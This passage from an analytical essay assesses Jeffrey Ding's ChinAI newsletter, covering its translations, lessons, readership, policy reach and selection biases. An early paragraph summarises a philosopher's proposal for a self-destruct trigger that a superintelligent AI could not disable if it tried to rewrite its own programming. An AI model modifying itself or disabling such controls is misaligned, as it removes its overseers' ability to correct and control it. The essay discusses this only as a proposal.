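- a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguished from the well-known "trolley problem" about whether to sacrifice one person to save several
- unemployment, where Zhao argued that Marx had failed to foresee high technology
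- people becoming alienated from one another
- AI weapons.

Zhao considered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, a longer-term threat to humanity's existence. One safeguard Zhao proposed was practically limitless energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines would not have to compete for it. This would remove one cause of conflict, but people and a superintelligence might still compete for land or raw materials. Zhao also wanted a kind of bomb inside each AI system that would destroy it if it tried to change its own programming. Designers would have to build a trigger that a machine cleverer than themselves could not disable.

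Zhao also thought that safety needed a new kind of politics based on *tianxia* ("all-under-heaven"), an ancient Chinese idea that he has developed into a theory of a single political order for the whole world. Ding summarised these proposals without assessing them. He was more interested in the essay as evidence against the "fiction" that nobody in China discussed AI ethics.

Zhou Zhihua, who leads an AI laboratory at Nanjing University, thought researchers should stay away from "strong AI", roughly a machine with a mind like a human's, even if it is possible. Unlike Zhao, a philosopher looking at AI from outside, Zhou was addressing fellow researchers in an article for the China Computer Federation, a professional association.

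Chinese scientists had been writing about superintelligent machines for some time. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article in which the computer scientist Huang Tiejun saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans.

Ding's examples on privacy were more concrete. The Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center had checked how transparent the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps were. Tencent had also asked the industry ministry to intervene in a dispute with Huawei, whose Honor Magic phone it accused of infringing users' privacy. Neither example is quite as strong as it looks, because a company can be transparent about collecting far too much data, and Tencent had commercial reasons to keep a rival away from its users.

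### Ding's five lessons

In April 2019 Ding drew five lessons from the year's translations, which support some of them much better than others.

The dates of the translations are more useful evidence of the language asymmetry than their contents. Chinese outlets translated major Western reports within a day or two, while the standards white paper took five months to reach English readers, the articles from the Xinjiang fair about nine, and Wang's profile of the Microsoft lab at least a year and a half. But Ding chose these texts, often because nobody else had translated them, so they can't show how long the delay usually was.

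Ding's claim that Western observers overrate Chinese AI rests mainly on Li's essay and the Huxiu article. They are good evidence about Tencent and fair evidence about the industry's dependence on other people's tools. The standards white paper also supports the claim, because its authors conceded a "relatively large" gap with developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips and had no obvious reason to understate China's strength. Li's essay is weaker evidence of how Tencent compared with American companies, whose departments may also hoard data. Ding told Fortune (2019) that reports that China led in AI patents and papers failed to mention that researchers outside China cited American ones more often.

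The third lesson is about surveillance. Ding argued that the government wanted AI for "social governance" as well as for growth and military strength, and that public security was therefore a large driver of the industry. His best evidence, stronger than anything from the Urumqi fair, was a list of the top 100 Chinese AI companies by the consultancy Yiou Intelligence, in which security firms were the largest group. The number of firms doesn't show how much they earned from security, however. The evidence on Xinjiang is thinner. It shows that companies wanted surveillance work there and that at least one had an official role, but not how much work they did.

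Ding also warned against "techno-nationalist" accounts that treat Chinese and American AI as separate. Microsoft Research Asia, a single but unusually influential lab, is a good example of how the two are connected. Zhou Ming, one of its first researchers, had taught at Tsinghua University for eight years before joining, and was still working for Microsoft 20 years later. But patriotism also helped to staff the American company's lab. According to Wang's profile, the scientists who had come back from America sang "My Chinese Heart" on stage at the lab's first anniversary party.

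Finally, Ding insisted that Chinese people care about AI ethics and privacy, and called it "absolutely dehumanizing" to say that they don't care about privacy. His few counterexamples are enough to refute such a sweeping denial. He also included "regular netizens" among those who care, but his examples were two professors, a research centre and a quarrel between companies. People may also object to how a company uses their data but accept how the police use it, and the reading list by Ding and colleagues separates these two kinds of privacy. Most of Ding's first-year examples concern companies. The clearest exception is the standards white paper, which briefly warns about government departments.

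## Who read ChinAI, and how far could they rely on it?

There seems to be no public subscriber count for ChinAI's first year. The earliest figure is from June 2019, when Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission's biography of him lists "more than 4,000 subscribers" for the newsletter.

| Date | Subscribers |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | More than 4,000 |
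| June 2020 | More than 7,000 |
| Spring 2022 | 10,000 |
| February 2023 | More than 12,000 |

Ding announced the 2022 figure in the fourth-anniversary issue of ChinAI, and the last figure comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023). The list grew fastest at the start, adding roughly 270 readers a month up to June 2019, compared with about half that between mid-2020 and spring 2022.

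Nearly all readers got ChinAI for free. In late 2019 Ding thanked "100+" paying subscribers, about 2% of the list. They got the same issues as everyone else, plus a document that sorted all the translations by category. Much of the money went to people who contributed translations and analysis.

For scale, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of technical AI safety research, had 889 subscribers a year after he started it in April 2018, according to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). Shah thought researchers in the field could account for only 100 to 200 of them. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found it very hard to tell why the ones he didn't know had signed up. Ding seems to have published even less about his own readers.

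Just over half of Shah's subscribers opened a typical issue, and 10% to 15% clicked on a link. Readers had to click a link to reach ChinAI's full translations. If Ding's readers behaved like Shah's, about 2,000 of the 4,000 would have opened an issue and only 400 to 600 would have clicked on anything. Most readers probably knew a given Chinese essay only from Ding's bullet points.

Readers also got issues less often than weekly. Ding had published 48 by 10 April 2019, or about five every six weeks, and by that August he was calling his translations "(sometimes) weekly". He has kept almost exactly the same pace since.

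### Beyond the mailing list

In 2018 the March report attracted more attention than the newsletter. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Governance of AI Program, gave the newsletter half a sentence in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, but wrote that "dozens of outlets" had cited the March report, including *The Washington Post* and Bloomberg. The March report also led to an interview with the BBC and an invitation to lecture to Washington policymakers at Georgetown University. Dafoe was writing partly for the program's funders, so he had reason to present its work favorably.

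The other half was about a different ChinAI, an interactive data project that the American think tank MacroPolo ran and Ding contributed to. A mention of "ChinAI" from 2018 or 2019 may therefore refer to MacroPolo's charts.

In July 2019 Fortune called ChinAI "widely read among China and A.I. experts". *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*, Costigan's set of interviews from that October, introduced Ding as a doctoral student who "might be better known" for the newsletter.

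Podcasts helped ChinAI find readers. Ding appeared on Sinica, a podcast about current affairs in China, in October 2018, and later on ChinaEconTalk and TechNode's show. His essay on the first year's lessons spread more widely than any single translation. *MIT Technology Review* ran a short version in April 2019, and TechNode reprinted the essay on 19 April.

The essay also drew one of the few published disagreements with ChinAI. The China Project expected four of Ding's five points to hold through 2019, but doubted the one about collaboration between American and Chinese researchers. The US Commerce Department was considering export controls on "emerging technologies". That same day the *Financial Times* had reported that Microsoft Research Asia, Ding's main example of fruitful collaboration, had co-written three papers with a university run by the Chinese military. Ding's point was mostly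 about the past, so a bleak forecast doesn't refute it. But the news exposed a gap in the essay, which praised the lab's part in training Chinese talent without discussing who else might benefit from its research.

### The *Foreign Affairs* article

The most prominent use of ChinAI's material in its first year was probably in *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine on international politics, on 16 November 2018. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, reviewed *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had founded Microsoft's Beijing lab. Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and using AI, for two reasons. He thought deep learning had been the one great breakthrough and the remaining work was turning it into products, which suited China's "hungry entrepreneurs" and its many competent engineers. He also thought that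 above a certain level of computing power and talent, the amount of data decides how good an algorithm is, and that China was "the Saudi Arabia of data".

The reviewers disputed both points. They wrote that deep learning's basic ideas were decades old, and that researchers had improved on them in many small and medium-sized steps and were still doing so. Laboratories that did basic research, where Lee conceded an American lead, would therefore keep finding things that entrepreneurs could not. Later work supported this objection, since the large language models of the following years depended on much new research.

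The reviewers replied that data is less like oil than Lee's phrase implies. Oil has many uses, but records of which news stories Chinese people read are mainly useful for predicting which ones they will read. The reviewers granted that China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and that its companies would probably stay strong in recognising faces on street cameras, but they didn't see how such narrow advantages would affect the military balance.

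They also thought Lee was too positive about government programmes. China's USD 150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only USD 12 billion since 2014, while Samsung alone spent nearly USD 27 billion on its chip business in 2017. The slow spending is fair evidence against the headline figure, but weak evidence of how well the USD 12 billion was spent.

Zwetsloot and his co-authors worried that exaggerating China's strength would encourage a race in which governments put accident-prone weapons into service too early. They still wanted the United States to pay for more basic research and to act against illicit technology transfer. They were arguing with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, among others. Schmidt had said in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025, but both dates have passed and American models still lead.

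One piece of evidence in the review almost certainly came through ChinAI. The reviewers wrote that "insiders at Tencent" had revealed that the company struggled to combine data from its different departments, which matches the essay by the investment writer Li Guofei that Ding had translated. Li, who was writing for Chinese investors, had heard this from Tencent employees. The sentence in *Foreign Affairs* doesn't name him, so an American official could not tell that the evidence was one writer's account of private conversations. Ding co-wrote the review, so this example shows that he could reach a larger audience, but not that other people were using his translations.

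### Did it change any decisions?

In December 2018 Ding contributed a chapter to *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2018), a collection of papers for a US defence programme. He had 23 co-authors, and a general on the Joint Staff wrote one of the introductions. Ding's chapter covered much the same material as his March report, from earlier science plans to the obstacles China faced.

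The collection carries a disclaimer that it does not represent US government policy. Its executive summary contains little of Ding's scepticism. The summary presents world politics as a contest between "digital liberal democracy" and "digital authoritarianism", and recommends that the United States "push back" on the authoritarian "heartlands". Ding agreed that the Chinese government wanted AI for social control, but someone who read only the summary would have pictured a much more unified and capable China than the one he described in his report.

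Besides testifying in June 2019, Ding gave an interview to the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, for its proposed principles on the ethical use of AI. There seems to be no public record of anyone in government tracing a law, budget or order to ChinAI or the March 2018 report. They may still have had a diffuse influence, for instance by making congressional staff warier of headlines about China "winning", but that would be very hard to measure.

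### One person's choices

Little criticism of ChinAI's method has been published, but its main weaknesses come from how Ding chose articles. He told McKinsey that he usually translated a piece he "really enjoyed reading that week". This is a good way to sustain a newsletter for eight years, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of Chinese opinion. An essay arguing that Tencent's algorithms are crude is more enjoyable than another article about a company improving its speech recognition. Ding already thought Westerners overrated Chinese AI, so he may also have noticed evidence for that view more readily. His conclusion about hype could still be right, even if his taste in articles influenced it.

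Many of the first year's texts came from three technology outlets, Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin. Publications like these rely on the companies they cover for interviews and often for advertising, and censors limit what they can publish. A writer for Huxiu could say that only Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI", but no Chinese outlet could publish a frank investigation of how the police in Xinjiang used facial recognition. ChinAI is therefore probably a better guide to the commercial weaknesses of Chinese AI companies than to their work for the police.

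*A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, an issue from August 2019, shows how misleading a striking article can be. Ding and Ryan Soh, a stock market analyst, translated two Chinese articles about a teacher in Shandong who had beaten pupils with textbooks. Local authorities had punished the teacher with a place on a "social credit" blacklist, a record of people they consider untrustworthy. Both articles described public controversy over the punishment, and one was an opinion piece against using credit systems for every social problem. Ding expected "such open criticism" to surprise many readers.

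Ding later added a note on a survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, in which 80% of 2,209 people approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. So the opinion piece was far from typical, at least as a judgement on social credit as a whole.

The survey also needs careful reading. More than 80% of respondents used a commercial credit scheme, while only 7% said they took part in one run by a local government, so many may have been approving of something like a loyalty programme. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a government policy to a stranger. And someone can like social credit in general but still think that blacklisting a teacher goes too far. Still, a reader with only the two translations would have badly misjudged the balance of opinion, and Ding did well to put the figures on the same page.

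### Checking the translations

Ding's best defence is that readers could check his work. He translated whole articles, so anyone could see whether his bullet points were fair. *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* (Anne, 2024), a Google Doc, opens with a warning that the translation is "informal and unofficial", then gives the original's author, outlet and date. Readers can comment in the margins, as they could in 2018.

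Comments are more useful against mistranslation than against a bad choice of text, because a commenter who knows Chinese can correct a phrase but cannot easily see which articles Ding passed over. Judging by Shah's click rates, most subscribers never opened the document.

Outside editors could do more to improve an issue. In summer 2019 Ding argued that newsletters need editors and began asking specialists to look over each issue. For the one on blacklists, he asked Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had also written for the defence collection, and Jeremy Daum, who runs a website that translates Chinese law. Daum found the second article, which explained how the blacklists worked in practice. Ahmed helped with technical terms and gave Ding's analysis a "sanity check". Their help improved the issue, which explained that Chinese people use "credit system" for several things,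 including government schemes, court blacklists and the central bank's credit records, and that the newspaper columnist may have confused some of them. It also noted that neither article mentioned any AI.

The 48 issues of the first year came before all this. *Fortune* wrote that a network of people in China helped Ding translate, but it was describing the summer of 2019. Late that year, Ding also published a report on a Beijing AI conference by someone who wished to remain anonymous, so readers could not judge what interest the writer might have had.

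Ding's comments made up for some of this. At the conference, the head of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute backed by the city government, said the academy had released the world's largest data set for training software to detect objects in images. Ding looked up the scientific paper and found that the data set came from the facial recognition company Megvii, which thanked the academy as one of three funders. A plain translation would have passed the claim on to English readers uncorrected. Shah thought strong opinions were part of why ChinAI succeeded, and in this case they also made it more accurate.

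But a newsletter with opinions can make a whole field think alike. Shah saw a risk that if nearly everyone in AI safety read his digest, they might all pick up the same belief from it and grow too confident because their colleagues believed it too. He wasn't very worried, because the digest covered so much that he doubted any single idea would spread widely. A typical issue of ChinAI, though, has only one main translation, and few of Ding's readers could check it against the Chinese. When ChinAI reached 10,000 subscribers in 2022, Ding wrote that newsletters dominated by one voice, often a man's, "can be detrimental if they get too big".

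ChinAI is still going, and a reader from 2018 would have found Ding's subjects in the spring of 2026 familiar. They included surveillance in Chinese universities and AI safety tests by the think tank that co-wrote the Tencent book. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), by another writer on Chinese technology, calls the newsletter "inimitable" and uses its name to refer to the whole subject of AI in China.
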